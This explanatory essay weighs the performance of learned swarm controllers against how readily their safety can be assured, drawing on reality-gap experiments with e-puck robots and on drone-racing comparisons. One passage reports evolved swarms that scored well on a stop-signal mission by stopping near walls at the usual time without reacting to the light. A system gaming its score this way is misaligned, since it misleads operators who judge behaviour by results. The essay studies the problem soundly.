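# Performance and Assurability in the Choice of Controllers for Autonomous Swarms

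## Swarm controllers and what it means to assure one

An autonomous swarm is a group of robots or drones whose joint behaviour arises from each member acting on local information, without a central controller. Each member runs its own controller, the software that turns sensor readings and messages into actions. Engineers can write that software by hand, let an algorithm assemble it from ready-made parts, or train a neural network. Their choice affects how well the swarm performs and how easily anyone can show that it will stay within set limits. People disagree about which controllers military and safety-critical swarms should use. Some argue that these swarms should use only controllers that people can inspect, because no authority could certify an opaque learned one. Others argue that this restriction would make swarms less effective in ways that matter in use.

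Most swarms are still experimental, and drone swarms typically need waivers from ordinary aviation rules before they can fly. Kegeleirs and Birattari (2025), in *Towards applied swarm robotics*, could not identify any reported commercial or industrial deployment. They attribute much of regulators' and operators' reluctance to uncertainty about how a swarm will behave, made worse by the difficulty of explaining its collective decisions.

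### A search by 20 drones

The word "swarm" has no settled meaning. *Swarm Robotics*, a study by Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses it for robots that coordinate their actions to pursue a common goal. By this definition, the 1,218 drones that Intel flew in a light show at the 2018 Winter Olympics were not a swarm despite their number, because an external computer commanded each of them and they made no decisions of their own.

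Suppose that 20 identical drones search a square of open country, two kilometres on a side, for a missing vehicle. The square contains a hospital, and the airspace over it is a forbidden zone. Each drone carries a camera, a satellite positioning receiver, a stored outline of the zone and a short-range radio that picks up the positions of nearby drones. An operator starts the search and can call it off but does not steer individual drones.

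Emergent behaviour is group behaviour that arises from interaction and appears in no single member's controller. The drones would show it if they spread out, parted into two streams around the hospital and closed up again behind it. Researchers disagree about how much more the term should imply, and some require that the result surprise an observer. Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that whether a behaviour counts as emergent depends on what the observer knows about the system's inner workings. They illustrate this with six objects moving evenly round a circle. The objects might be fixed to one turning wheel, drifting in the same current, robots reacting to one another, or robots whose controllers are designed to keep them in a circle. The motion is identical in every case, so a reviewer who only watches a flight cannot tell what kind of controller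 produced it.

### Five controllers for the same search

Designers traditionally looked for suitable interaction rules by hand. *Designing robot swarms* (Garzón Ramos and Hauert, 2024) describes automatic methods as turning the task into an optimisation problem, in which a search process looks for a controller that lets the robots do a specified job together. Both approaches can produce a readable controller.

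Hand-written rules for the 20 drones might be a list in order of priority:

1. Turn back at the edge of the search area, and 50 metres short of the forbidden zone.
2. If another drone is closer than 30 metres, move apart.
3. If the camera picks up a possible vehicle, circle it and report.
4. Otherwise, fly the search pattern.

As a baseline, *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) uses a hand-written search-and-rescue controller with much the same form. Wall avoidance comes first, then avoidance of other robots, then search, then response to a target. A reviewer who opens such a controller finds a page of conditions and thresholds.

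A finite-state machine is always in one of a few named states, such as "search", "avoid" or "track", and moves between them under stated conditions. Chocolate, an automatic design method that *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees* uses for comparison, builds state machines for small ground robots from twelve prewritten modules. Six are behaviours, such as exploring and moving towards or away from neighbours, and six are conditions, such as the colour of the floor or the number of robots nearby. An optimisation algorithm picks and tunes the modules, using at most four states and four transitions out of each. These limits allow on the order of 6<sup>20</sup> combinations, several quadrillion, before tuning. The reviewer receives one of them, as a diagram with at most four boxes and sixteen arrows. A controller assembled like this from a fixed set of separately written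 behaviours and switching conditions is a modular controller.

A behaviour tree can use the same modules but puts the switching logic in a different place. In a state machine, each state holds its own exits, so adding a state may mean editing several old ones. In a tree, the behaviours are leaves, and the branches above them determine which one runs. Game programmers took up trees because their state machines scaled poorly and were hard to extend or reuse, according to Iovino, Scukins and colleagues (2020) in *A Survey of Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI*. To make the 20 drones land on low battery, an engineer would add one branch near the top. The reviewer reads the tree from the root down. In *CommandSwarm*, Majeed and Majid (2026) had a language model write behaviour trees from spoken or typed orders, while a conventional program checked each tree against a list of permitted swarm actions.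 They concluded that this check and a safety filter on the orders remain necessary, because a model that writes good trees is not enough on its own for autonomous use.

All three are inspectable controllers, meaning that a person can read and follow their decision logic, whoever or whatever wrote it. An optimisation process sets the parameters of a learned controller, which is usually a neural network. The controller is opaque when nobody can read its decision logic from those parameters.

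How opaque a neural network is depends partly on its size. EvoStick, a method described in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, evolves very small networks by trying many sets of weights in simulation and breeding from the best. Each network has 25 inputs. Eight come from proximity sensors, eight from light sensors and three from ground sensors, four encode the direction of neighbours, one counts them, and one is a constant. The inputs connect directly to two outputs that set the wheel speeds, so the whole controller is 50 numbers between −5 and 5. A variant in *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, for robots that coordinate through marks they leave in their surroundings, has 61 inputs, 7 outputs and 427 weights. A reviewer can work out by hand what such a network does for any one set of readings, but no single weight stands for a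 rule such as "stay out of the hospital's airspace".

The far end of the range consists of larger networks trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In *Probabilistic Energy Modeling Unifies Versatile Swarm Control*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained separate drone networks for passing through obstacles, racing, formation flying and tracking, froze them, and then trained a small gating network that blends their outputs to suit the task. They flew the combined controller on up to 16 real quadrotors. A reviewer can inspect its layers of weights and its attention scores, which show how much each of a drone's six nearest neighbours counts at a given moment. Zhou and colleagues tried to explain those scores with a simpler substitute model, which reached an R<sup>2</sup> of 0.618 on data held back from fitting, accounting for about 62%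 of the variation in the scores. They caution that this analysis describes the substitute rather than the network, and that it shows associations without establishing causes.

### Modular, inspectable, verifiable, predictable

Debate about these controllers often conflates four properties. A controller is modular if it consists of parts that engineers can test or replace separately. It is inspectable if a person can follow its logic. It is verifiable against a stated requirement, such as that no drone enters the zone, if some method can establish that it meets that requirement. A swarm is predictable if someone can say beforehand, at least within a known margin, what it will do under given conditions. As defined here, only predictability is primarily a property of the swarm rather than of the controller. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), a notice announcing a study of the "black box" problem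 in military AI, points to lasting ambiguity over what "predictable" and "understandable" mean for such systems.

Zhou and colleagues built a modular controller, to which new specialist networks can be added without changing the old ones, but each module is a neural network that nobody can read. For this reason, Dixon distinguishes modularity from transparency in *Verifying Autonomous Robots*, a lecture on checking robot software, saying that modules help with verification, design and reuse, but that the inside of a module must also be open to inspection.

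A reviewer can verify some requirements without understanding the purpose of a controller's parts. For example, if every input to a 50-weight network stays between 0 and 1, the largest signal that can reach a wheel is the sum of that wheel's positive weights, so the reviewer can check that limit from the weights alone. An opaque controller may also be statistically predictable, if several hundred searches under the same conditions all finish in about the same time. Conversely, a proof that no drone ever enters the hospital's airspace would not establish which drone will find the vehicle or when.

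A controller can also be easy to read but hard to predict, and for swarms this is the more awkward case. Vega and Nowzari describe agents that move forward at constant speed, each with a one-bit sensor that detects whether another agent is in a cone ahead. An agent turns one way at full rate if it detects another, and the other way if it doesn't. The rule is simple, but few people would guess from reading it that, under the right conditions, the agents end up milling round a common circle. In one simulation, the circle took about 100 seconds to form from random starting positions.

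The four rules for the drones have the same weakness. If the forbidden zone comes within 200 metres of the edge of the search area, rule 1 leaves a usable strip 150 metres wide. Six drones can pass through side by side, because the five spaces between them take up exactly 150 metres, but eight need 210 metres. Rules 1 and 2 then conflict, and because rule 1 has priority, the drones crowd together, about 21 metres apart if they space themselves evenly. If rule 2 had priority instead, the line would take up 210 metres in a 200-metre gap, and at least one drone would cross either the outer edge or the border of the hospital's airspace. The rules are sensible and readable, but none of them determines how many drones will reach the gap together. That depends on the wind, where the search began and which radios are working. An engineer who anticipated this gap could write a rule for it, but it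 is hard to know which gaps to anticipate, and Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains how individual rules relate to group behaviour.

### Assurance of the member and of the group

Assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system will behave within stated limits, and assurability is how readily developers can get that evidence. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Wilson and colleagues, 2023), a proposed procedure for making the safety case for swarms, uses an international standard's definition of assurance as "adequate confidence that an entity will fulfil requirements for quality". It lists conformance to standards, verification, validation and certification among the tasks involved.

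Dixon distinguishes verification ("Are we building the system right?") from validation ("Are we building the right system?"). For the drones, verification would check that the software turns each one back 50 metres short of the zone, as specified. The methods include physical trials, simulation and model checking, which automatically searches every state that a model of the system can reach. Validation would check whether 50 metres is enough in a strong wind, whether the stored outline matches the hospital's real airspace, and whether a search of this kind finds vehicles at all. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance of the evidence. Developers often present that evidence as an assurance case, a structured written argument that the system is acceptable for a stated use.

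A swarm needs all of this at two levels, for each robot and for the group as a whole. Abeywickrama and colleagues point out that existing robot standards concern single machines and do not cover safety properties that arise at the level of the swarm. Their worked example is a public cloakroom where robots fetch and store coats. Some of its requirements apply to each robot, such as a speed limit of 0.5 metres per second within two metres of a trained worker. Others apply only to the whole group, such as a 10% limit on the share of robots standing idle away from the delivery point, or a limit on how often the robots collectively come close to people in 1,000 seconds. The requirements also cover faults, for example what may happen to the collision rate when a tenth of the swarm loses communication.

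Evidence about one drone does not carry over to the swarm. Even if each drone had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of straying into the zone on a flight, the chance that at least one drone in the swarm strayed would be about 2%. The chances are not independent, because the drones react to one another. The eight drones in the gap would get into difficulty together, which a test of one drone flying alone would never reveal. Evidence about a swarm of one size does not establish how a swarm of another size will behave, either. Dixon asks how anyone can be sure that a property verified for *n* robots still holds for *n* + 1.

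Researchers have gathered little evidence about robot groups outside the laboratory. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) includes a survey of 330 papers on multi-robot systems and swarms published at four leading conferences over the previous five years. Only 8% report an outdoor experiment, and only 1% report one with more than three drones.

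### The two arguments

The case for effectiveness has three premises.

- E1. Restricting swarms to inspectable controllers lowers the performance they can reach.
- E2. The lost performance matters in use: missions fail, or people come to harm, that a better controller would have spared.
- E3. Developers can assure learned controllers well enough to field them.

It follows that a blanket restriction is a mistake. The case for restriction also has three premises.

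- R1. Nobody should field a swarm without evidence that its behaviour stays within bounds.
- R2. Developers cannot supply that evidence for opaque controllers at a bearable cost.
- R3. They can supply it for inspectable ones.

It follows that only inspectable controllers belong in military and safety-critical swarms.

E3 and R2 collide head-on, and much turns on "well enough" and "bearable". Lawyers meet the same issue in another form. Whether an AI process can count as discriminating, in the legal sense of telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, when nobody can explain its outcome is the first of ten questions in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), a commentary on military uses of AI. The other premises can fail independently of that quarrel. Someone could deny E1, on the ground that readable controllers perform just as well, and deny R3 too, on the ground that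 a readable rule for one drone settles little about 20. The sections that follow take up these questions:

| Section | Question | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| Robot experiments in which restricted controllers did better | Does restriction still cost performance after the reality gap, the difference between simulation and real machines, has taken its toll? | E1 |
| Tasks on which learned controllers do better | Where is the loss real, and how large is it? | E1, E2 |
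| What can be proved about a swarm's behaviour | How far do proofs reach from the member to the group, and does readability help? | R2, R3 |
| Testing a swarm and the rules for fielding it | How many trials would count as enough evidence, and what do military test rules demand? | R1, R2 |
| Running a learned controller under a verified monitor | Can a small checked program that overrides the network stand in for assurance of the network itself? | E3, R2 |
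| Whether performance requires opacity | Is the trade between the two a fact about the tasks or a habit of design? | E1 |
| Who bears the cost of assurance in a military competition | Can one side afford to pay for safety when its rival may not? | E2, R2 |
| What the evidence supports | Which premises hold, and for which swarms? | All |

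## Robot experiments in which restricted controllers did better

Premise E1 holds that restricting swarms to inspectable controllers lowers the performance they can reach. Researchers at IRIDIA, a laboratory of the Université libre de Bruxelles, have repeatedly found the reverse on real robots. The premise does hold in the simulator where the designer chooses a controller, since having fewer to choose from should not lead to a better one.

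### Why a smaller choice can win

Designers cannot try out hundreds of thousands of candidate controllers on real robots, so they search in simulation. Write s(*c*) for the score of a controller *c* in the simulator, r(*c*) for its score on real robots, and d(*c*) = s(*c*) − r(*c*) for the drop between the two. Let *a* be the controller with the highest simulated score in a restricted class, and *b* the one with the highest simulated score in a wider class that includes the restricted one. Then

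s(*b*) ≥ s(*a*),

because the wider search could have picked *a* as well. On real robots, however,

r(*a*) > r(*b*) whenever d(*b*) − d(*a*) > s(*b*) − s(*a*).

The restricted controller wins if the other one loses more on the way to reality than it had gained in simulation.

There is reason to expect a larger drop in performance from simulation to real robots in the wider class of controllers. Simulated scores contain simulator error, so a search for the highest score tends to pick candidates whose errors raise their scores, and a more varied set of candidates is likely to include more such errors. In *Automatic design of stigmergy-based behaviours for robot swarms*, Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari evolved neural networks for robots that had to pass through a narrow gate and gather in a green region. The evolved robots followed the walls to the gate, which worked in simulation, but the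 real robots got stuck against the walls and did worse than robots moving at random.

Statisticians know the problem as the bias–variance tradeoff. A very flexible model fits even the accidents in its training data, so a different sample would have produced a quite different model. This sensitivity is called variance. A rigid model changes little from sample to sample but may be unable to express the true pattern, and the resulting error is called bias. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2014), in *An Experiment in Automatic Design of Robot Swarms*, apply this to swarms, with the simulator in place of the training data. Evolved networks are flexible enough to fit the simulator's quirks, while a fixed set of modules adds bias and reduces variance. The restriction helps only if the modules can still express a good solution, which depends heavily on the people who write them. Hasselmann, in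 a thesis on combining the two approaches, considers the main drawback of modular methods to be that they need experts in swarm robotics to create the modules, whereas neural methods need very little such expertise.

The inequality assumes that the wider class contains the narrower one and that the search finds the best controller in each. Neither assumption quite fits Chocolate and EvoStick, the modular and neural design methods that most of the experiments compare. Chocolate's state machines keep track of which state they are in, whereas EvoStick's networks respond only to the current sensor readings, so each can produce behaviour that the other cannot. Chocolate's space of controllers is smaller than EvoStick's but not contained in it.

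### How Chocolate assembles a controller

In *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015) built the method for the e-puck, a two-wheeled robot seven centimetres across. Its eight infrared sensors detect light and nearby obstacles, three floor sensors distinguish black, grey and white, and a separate board gives the distance and direction of other e-pucks within 70 centimetres. The twelve modules use only these readings and stay the same for every task.

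| Behaviours (what the robot does) | Conditions (when it may switch) |
|---|---|
| Explore at random | The floor is black |
| Stand still | The floor is grey |
| Move towards the light | The floor is white |
| Move away from the light | Many neighbours are near |
| Move towards neighbours | Few neighbours are near |
| Move away from neighbours | A fixed chance comes up |

Every behaviour except standing still includes obstacle avoidance. Ten times a second, the robot carries out its current behaviour and then checks the conditions for leaving it. If one holds, the robot moves to the state that condition leads to; if several hold, it picks one at random. Many conditions also have a tunable probability, which makes the controller a probabilistic finite-state machine.

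One such controller has only two states. A robot heads towards its neighbours until it reaches black floor, where it stops. A stopped robot starts moving again if it is on grey floor. Otherwise it has a 25% chance of doing so at each check, so each stop lasts about 0.4 seconds on average.

Chocolate searches for a good machine with an algorithm called Iterated F-race:

1. It draws a random set of candidate machines from those that the limits on states and transitions allow.
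2. It runs the candidates in simulation on one random starting arrangement of the robots, then on another, and so on.
3. After each arrangement, a statistical test compares the scores so far, and the algorithm drops any candidate that is significantly worse than at least one other.
4. When the race ends, it draws new candidates, most of them similar to the survivors, and starts another race.
5. When it has used up its budget of simulated runs, typically 200,000, it returns the best machine, which goes onto the robots unchanged.

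EvoStick uses the same budget and simulator. It starts with 100 random networks, tests each in ten simulated runs, keeps the best 20 and replaces the other 80 with copies of those 20 that have randomly altered weights. Each generation takes 1,000 runs, so the budget allows at most 200 generations.

### Nine kinds of network on 20 robots

EvoStick is a basic method, and a better one might have closed the gap. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, which compared EvoStick with eight other ways of evolving a network, all using the same inputs and outputs. Two used CMA-ES, which many researchers consider among the most effective evolutionary algorithms, and two used its close relative xNES. In each pair, one network connected the inputs directly to the wheels and the other had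 a hidden layer of 14 nodes and about 350 weights. The other four used NEAT, which evolves a network's wiring along with its weights. They differed in whether evolution began with a connected or an unconnected network, and in whether it could create loops, which give a network some memory.

The baselines were Chocolate and a random walk, in which a robot drives straight until it meets an obstacle, turns for a random time and sets off again. The swarms, each of 20 e-pucks, performed five missions in a walled arena of 4.91 square metres.

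| Mission | Task | Time | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation | Gather on either of two black areas | 180 s | Robots on the more crowded area, added up over time |
| Homing | Cross the arena to a black area | 120 s | Robots on it at the end |
| Foraging | Travel between black "food" and a white "nest" | 180 s | Round trips |
| Shelter | Gather in a white area with walls on three sides | 180 s | Robots inside, added up over time |
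| Directional gate | Pass through a gate from north to south | 120 s | Correct crossings minus wrong-way ones |

Each design method ran ten times on each mission, with 200,000 simulated runs per design, and produced 50 controllers. The nine neural methods and Chocolate produced 500 in total. All the methods used the standard precautions against the reality gap, which are noise in the simulated sensors and motors and random starting positions. Nobody adapted a method to a mission or adjusted a controller after seeing it on the robots. Hasselmann and colleagues ran the robot trials in random order, discarded none, and scored them automatically from an overhead camera.

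In simulation, every design method beat the random walk, and the networks generally did about as well as Chocolate, sometimes better. On the real robots, all nine kinds of network did significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. Chocolate's scores also fell, but much less than the networks' scores. The small differences among the networks in simulation disappeared on the robots, and the advanced algorithms had no relevant advantage over EvoStick in either setting.

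In *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*, Ligot and Birattari later measured the drop using two missions, ten designs per method for each mission, and again 20 e-pucks. Chocolate's real scores were on average 29% below its simulated ones, and EvoStick's were 81% below. At those rates, EvoStick would need a simulated score nearly four times Chocolate's to equal it on the robots.

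### A poor simulator or overfitting

Faults in the simulator alone do not seem to explain why some controllers did worse on real robots. Every method faced the same faults, and the random walk, which had not been optimised, scored about the same in simulation and on real robots, so the simulator was reasonably accurate for that controller. Hasselmann and colleagues did find that simulated robots slid along walls and past each other, while real ones got stuck and formed clusters. Simulated robots were also identical, whereas real ones differ slightly in their sensors and motors, so the circles that the networks produced in simulation came out squashed and irregular on real robots.

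If overfitting causes the drop in performance, a drop should also appear between two simulators when neither is more realistic than the other. In *Simulation-only experiments to mimic the effects of the reality gap*, Ligot and Birattari designed controllers on one simulation model and tested them on a second, which they call a pseudo-reality. The scores dropped even though the second model was no more complex than the first. They had chosen the second model by trial and error to reproduce earlier results from real robots, which weakens the test. They therefore repeated it with many models drawn at random from around the original, and the scores dropped again.

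The second model predicted real scores better than the one originally used for design, so it might also have been a better model for designing controllers. *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms* tested this by redesigning the controllers on the second model and running them on the robots. Chocolate's average drop was 25% instead of 29%, and EvoStick's was 86% instead of 81%, both differences well within the margins of error. A review, *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, also considers better simulators an unlikely solution, because no simulation is ever identical to the system and simulating thousands of robots in fine detail would take more computing power than anyone can reasonably provide.

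Ligot and Birattari then collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies and compared each one's simulated and real scores. For controllers from neural methods, the simulator used in the design was typically wrong by about five times the real score. For modular controllers it was wrong by about a third, and for those by human designers by a little less. When they used the design simulator to predict which of two controllers from the same study would do better on real robots, it was right 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Even the better second model was right only 54% of the time.

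This matters for assurance as well as performance, because swarm developers rely heavily on simulated tests. These tests give a fair idea of how a modular e-puck controller will score on real robots, but almost no idea of how an evolved network will.

### Human experts with and without the modules

The cleanest test of the inequality involves human programmers, because someone free to write any program can also write any program the modules allow. Francesca and colleagues recruited five researchers with about two years' experience of swarm robotics. Each invented a task for 20 e-pucks without knowing the modules, then solved two of the others' tasks. They could write any program for one task, but for the other they had to assemble a state machine from the twelve modules, under the same limits as the automatic method. They had four hours per task and could test only in simulation.

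The researchers compared these designs on real robots with those of EvoStick and Vanilla. Vanilla, Chocolate's predecessor, used the same modules but ran only one race. Across the five tasks, the experts restricted to modules came first and Vanilla second. EvoStick and the unrestricted experts did significantly worse than either. The unrestricted programs had scored well in simulation but performed worse on the real robots. Francesca and colleagues had expected the opposite, and write that the results "proved us wrong".

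The unrestricted experts wrote ordinary code, so reviewers could inspect their controllers too, but these controllers still suffered from the reality gap. The other designs benefited from the small range of controllers that a designer could build, and a rule requiring only that controllers be readable would not have limited that range.

Vanilla had lost to people using its own modules, which suggested that its search was weak, so Francesca and colleagues replaced the single race with a series of races to create Chocolate. In the 2015 study, Chocolate beat both Vanilla and the experts restricted to modules on the same five tasks. The two rounds of the comparison took 350 runs with the 20 robots.

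The results for individual tasks were less uniform. When the robots had to form a connected network covering as much ground as possible, EvoStick and the experts with modules did best, and Vanilla had trouble with the reality gap. When they had to cover the edge of a black circle and the surface of a white square, EvoStick failed completely in four of its ten runs. On a third task, the methods' results differed by only a few centimetres.

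Francesca and colleagues acknowledge the main limits and planned further studies of teams and different amounts of design time. The five experts came from one laboratory and were all co-authors of the study, so they are not a representative sample of swarm designers, and the result holds only for them under these conditions. The ban on testing with real robots also mattered, because it kept everyone from changing a program after seeing, for example, robots stuck to a wall. Only one expert solved each task in each way, so a difference on a single task may reflect how well one person did that day.

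All of these experiments measured performance but not assurability. On the task where the methods tied, a swarm could score well while breaking the one rule that a safety assessor would care about. The robots had to cover the arena while staying out of three black circles, much as the 20 drones must search their square while staying out of the hospital's airspace. The score was the average distance from a point in the arena to the nearest robot outside the circles, measured at the end of the run. A robot inside a circle at the end did not count towards coverage, but there was no further penalty, and a robot that had crossed a circle earlier in the run was not penalised at all.

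### Different robots and newer missions

Most of this evidence comes from a single type of robot, and a design method might do well only because it suits that robot. In *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms*, Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues (2023) also applied Chocolate and EvoStick to the Mercator, a ground robot about three times the size of the e-puck with equivalent sensors. They used three robots of each type, three missions and 120 controllers. Chocolate's controllers behaved satisfactorily on both real robots, but EvoStick's usually failed to reproduce their simulated behaviour on either.

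They also loaded controllers designed for one type of robot onto the other. In simulation, EvoStick's controllers beat Chocolate's on the type they were designed for and lost to them on the other, which is the reversal that the inequality describes. To the researchers' surprise, EvoStick's controllers did better on real Mercators than on real e-pucks, although EvoStick was made for the e-puck, so the size of the reality gap depends on the robot as well as on the design method. The study is small, and they call it preliminary. A longer version, *Transferability in the Automatic Off-Line Design of Robot Swarms* (2024), also reports that designing a new controller for the new robot gives better performance than transferring a finished one. Test results from one type of robot therefore can't be assumed to hold on another, even for a modular controller.

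Salman, Garzón Ramos and Birattari gave robots a lamp that leaves a fading coloured trail on a specially coated floor, so that they can coordinate through the marks. They compared a new modular method, Habanero, with evolved networks of 427 weights, ten human designers using Habanero's modules, and a random walk, on four missions with eight e-pucks. Habanero ranked first overall on the real robots, followed by the humans and then the networks. In a mission where the robots had to gather anywhere, the three design methods did equally well in simulation, but Habanero's controllers did significantly better than the others on the real robots. The humans' state machines also failed in this mission, as their robots laid trails continuously and became trapped in small groups around their own marks. A readable controller built from tested modules can therefore also overfit.

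Another of these missions required the robots to keep moving until a blue light came on at a random moment, and then to stand still. Some evolved swarms scored well without reacting properly to the light. Their robots drifted to the walls and stopped there at about the time the light usually appeared. An operator who judged such a swarm by its score would think it obeyed a stop signal.

Two further comparisons produced ties. *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees* reports that, in many settings, trees assembled from modules did no better than state machines, so the choice between these two inspectable forms seems to matter little for performance. In *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024) had five "shepherd" robots gather, scatter or herd ten "sheep" whose rules the designers did not know.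 Over nine scenarios, they found no significant difference between a modular method and evolved networks of 192 weights, and both beat three experienced human designers. But they tested only in simulation, where earlier comparisons had also found the two approaches close.

### How far the results reach

Birattari co-authored all of these comparisons, and his laboratory developed Chocolate, EvoStick and the simulator settings behind them. The protocols are careful, but researchers outside the laboratory contributed little. The experiments also share a robot that senses little and a set of tasks that are mostly gathering, spreading out and going back and forth. Kegeleirs and Birattari describe e-pucks as having noisy sensors and unreliable motors, and note that robots in foraging experiments typically carry nothing.

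Laboratory swarms are also crowded. Twenty e-pucks spread evenly over 4.91 square metres are about half a metre apart, which is within the range at which they sense each other. Twenty drones spread over the four square kilometres of the search would be about 450 metres apart. Kegeleirs and Birattari expect such sparse swarms to need different control strategies, and it is unclear whether twelve modules of this kind would be enough. With more capable sensors, a fixed set of modules might leave out more of what a good solution needs, and the added bias would then outweigh the reduction in variance.

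The networks were weak competitors. They had between 50 and a few hundred weights, most had no memory, and the researchers did not adjust the algorithms to the mission. Hasselmann and colleagues acknowledge that people who tailor the optimisation to one mission can tackle more complex ones. They do not conclude that networks are unsuitable, because in their view limiting a designer to modules is one form of regularisation, which keeps a flexible model from fitting accidental patterns, and neural networks have others. They think the most promising option is to build regularisation into the evolutionary methods, and they mention early stopping, which ends the search before it begins to fit the simulator's quirks. If that works, a network could gain the same protection while remaining unreadable.

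The networks also never learned from a real robot. *Innate Motivation for Robot Swarms by Minimizing Surprise* (2024) describes an alternative, online evolution, in which robots evolve their networks while they operate. This avoids the reality gap because there is no simulator to overfit, and the study reports swarm behaviours evolved this way on real robots. However, online evolution is slower than simulation and puts untested controllers on hardware that can wear out. This is tolerable for a small ground robot in a walled arena but much harder to accept for a drone near a hospital. Some mixed approaches run occasional robot trials during a simulated search to learn where the simulator's predictions fail.

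In 2025, Kegeleirs and Birattari suspected that the larger networks engineers train by reinforcement learning also suffer from the reality gap, because the two researchers saw few convincing experiments with real swarms. Zhou and colleagues have since flown such networks on real quadrotors, so a large drop in performance between simulation and real robots is not inevitable.

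## Tasks on which learned controllers do better

Drone racing is a much harder control problem than the e-pucks' missions. A racing quadrotor flies at up to 100 km/h through a fixed sequence of square gates, with openings typically about 1.5 metres wide, and a small error at one gate can end the race. Comparisons of learned and conventional controllers on the same real aircraft are the best evidence for premise E1, although most involve one drone rather than a swarm.

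### Planning and learning on the same drone

Conventional racing controllers mostly use optimal control. An engineer specifies a mathematical model of the drone, an objective and a set of limits, and a solver computes the commands that best meet the objective within those limits. In model predictive control (MPC), the solver plans a short way ahead, the drone carries out the first command, and the solver plans again from the drone's new state, many times a second. A reviewer can inspect the model, the objective, the limits and the planned path, although there are no if-then rules to read.

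*Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a network trained by reinforcement learning with two controllers of this kind. The first, trajectory tracking, computes the fastest possible flight in advance, which takes hours, and then uses MPC to keep the drone on that schedule. The second, contouring control, starts from a simpler path and chooses its speed along that path during the flight. Both had performed best in recent work, and Romero had helped to develop contouring control.

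All three methods used the same simplified model of the drone. The researchers tested them in a simulator built on that model, in a second simulator with more accurate aerodynamics, and on a real drone. The table gives the average lap time and the share of successful runs.

| Controller | Simulator used for design | More accurate simulator | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory tracking | 4.92 s, 44% | None successful | None successful |
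| Contouring control | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.54 s, 50% |
| Reinforcement learning | 5.14 s, 100% | 5.26 s, 100% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Here the inspectable controllers had the larger reality gap. Trajectory tracking gave the fastest laps in the simulator used for design, but the real drone crashed immediately after launch. A time-optimal plan always uses all the available thrust, which leaves none to correct the deviations that any model error causes. The network was slowest in the design simulator but lost much less performance on the real drone.

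Those failure rates exaggerate the difference, because nobody would deploy a planner that crashes at launch. Earlier studies had made both planners reliable by slowing them down. Trajectory tracking with a lower thrust limit succeeded every time, at 6.12 seconds a lap. Contouring control averaged 5.8 seconds after an expert tuned it by hand at the track. The network, with no tuning on the real drone, was about 13% faster than trajectory tracking and 8% faster than contouring control. However, it failed in 15% of its real runs, and trajectory tracking, the slowest of the three, was the most reliable.

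The gap widened on a more powerful aircraft. Song and colleagues built a drone with a maximum thrust 12 times its weight, and their network flew it for 15 laps without a failure, reaching 108 km/h. Trajectory tracking crashed on this drone, and contouring control could not get through all the gates, even after an expert spent a long time tuning it at the track.

### Optimising the task instead of a plan

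Song and colleagues then tested whether the network had won because reinforcement learning is a better optimiser. They found no advantage when they trained a network on the same objective as the MPC, which was to stay close to the precomputed trajectory. The network followed the trajectory less accurately than the MPC did, and both failed in the more accurate simulator.

The other possibility was that the network had a better objective. At each time step *k*, its reward was

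r(*k*) = ‖g − p(*k* − 1)‖ − ‖g − p(*k*)‖ − 0.01‖ω(*k*)‖,

where g is the centre of the next gate, p is the drone's position and ω is its rate of rotation. The first two terms measure how much closer the drone has come to the gate, and the third discourages violent turning. There is also a penalty of 10 for a collision and a bonus of 10 for finishing. Nothing in the reward refers to a path. In simulation, a network trained this way got through the gates under the more accurate aerodynamics, while one trained by the same algorithm to track the trajectory did not. A drone that drifts off a planned trajectory has to return to where the schedule says it should be, even if it can't get there in time. A drone rewarded for progress only has to reach the gate from where it is.

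Classic optimal control cannot use this reward because the resulting problem is too irregular for its solvers. Engineers therefore split the task into a plan and a controller that follows it. Song and colleagues note that engineers also like this split because they can interpret each part's output. If the 20 search drones followed planned paths, a reviewer could check each path for crossings into the hospital's airspace before the drone moved. Learned controllers gain speed here by doing without the planned path, which is the easiest part to inspect.

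### Races against human champions

Song and colleagues' drones got their positions from a motion-capture system, a set of fixed cameras around the arena. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that used only sensors on the drone. Swift raced three human champions on an indoor track with seven gates and won 15 of 25 races, including the fastest one. It lost four races after colliding with the opponent, four after colliding with a gate, and two because it was slower.

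Kaufmann and colleagues also compared Swift with trajectory tracking, but only in simulation. Trajectory tracking was fastest when the simulated drone was simple and knew its exact position, but it could not finish a lap once the researchers added realistic sensor errors or aerodynamics. Two other learned controllers also failed in these conditions, including one trained with randomised physics and sensor readings. Swift differed in that it had been retrained with the simulator's errors, which Kaufmann and colleagues had measured in about 50 seconds of real flight. When they gave every method the same model of the sensor errors, all of them improved, but only Swift finished reliably.

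A stronger test came in April 2025, at a competition in Abu Dhabi whose organisers supplied the drones, designed the track and banned external positioning. *Champion-level drone racing* and the work of Song and colleagues both came from one laboratory at the University of Zurich, but a team from Delft University of Technology won in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning controller as a network with three layers of 64 neurons. It needs far less computing than planning a trajectory and then following it. The network sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second, which matters near the drone's physical limits, where the conventional inner control loops behave unpredictably.

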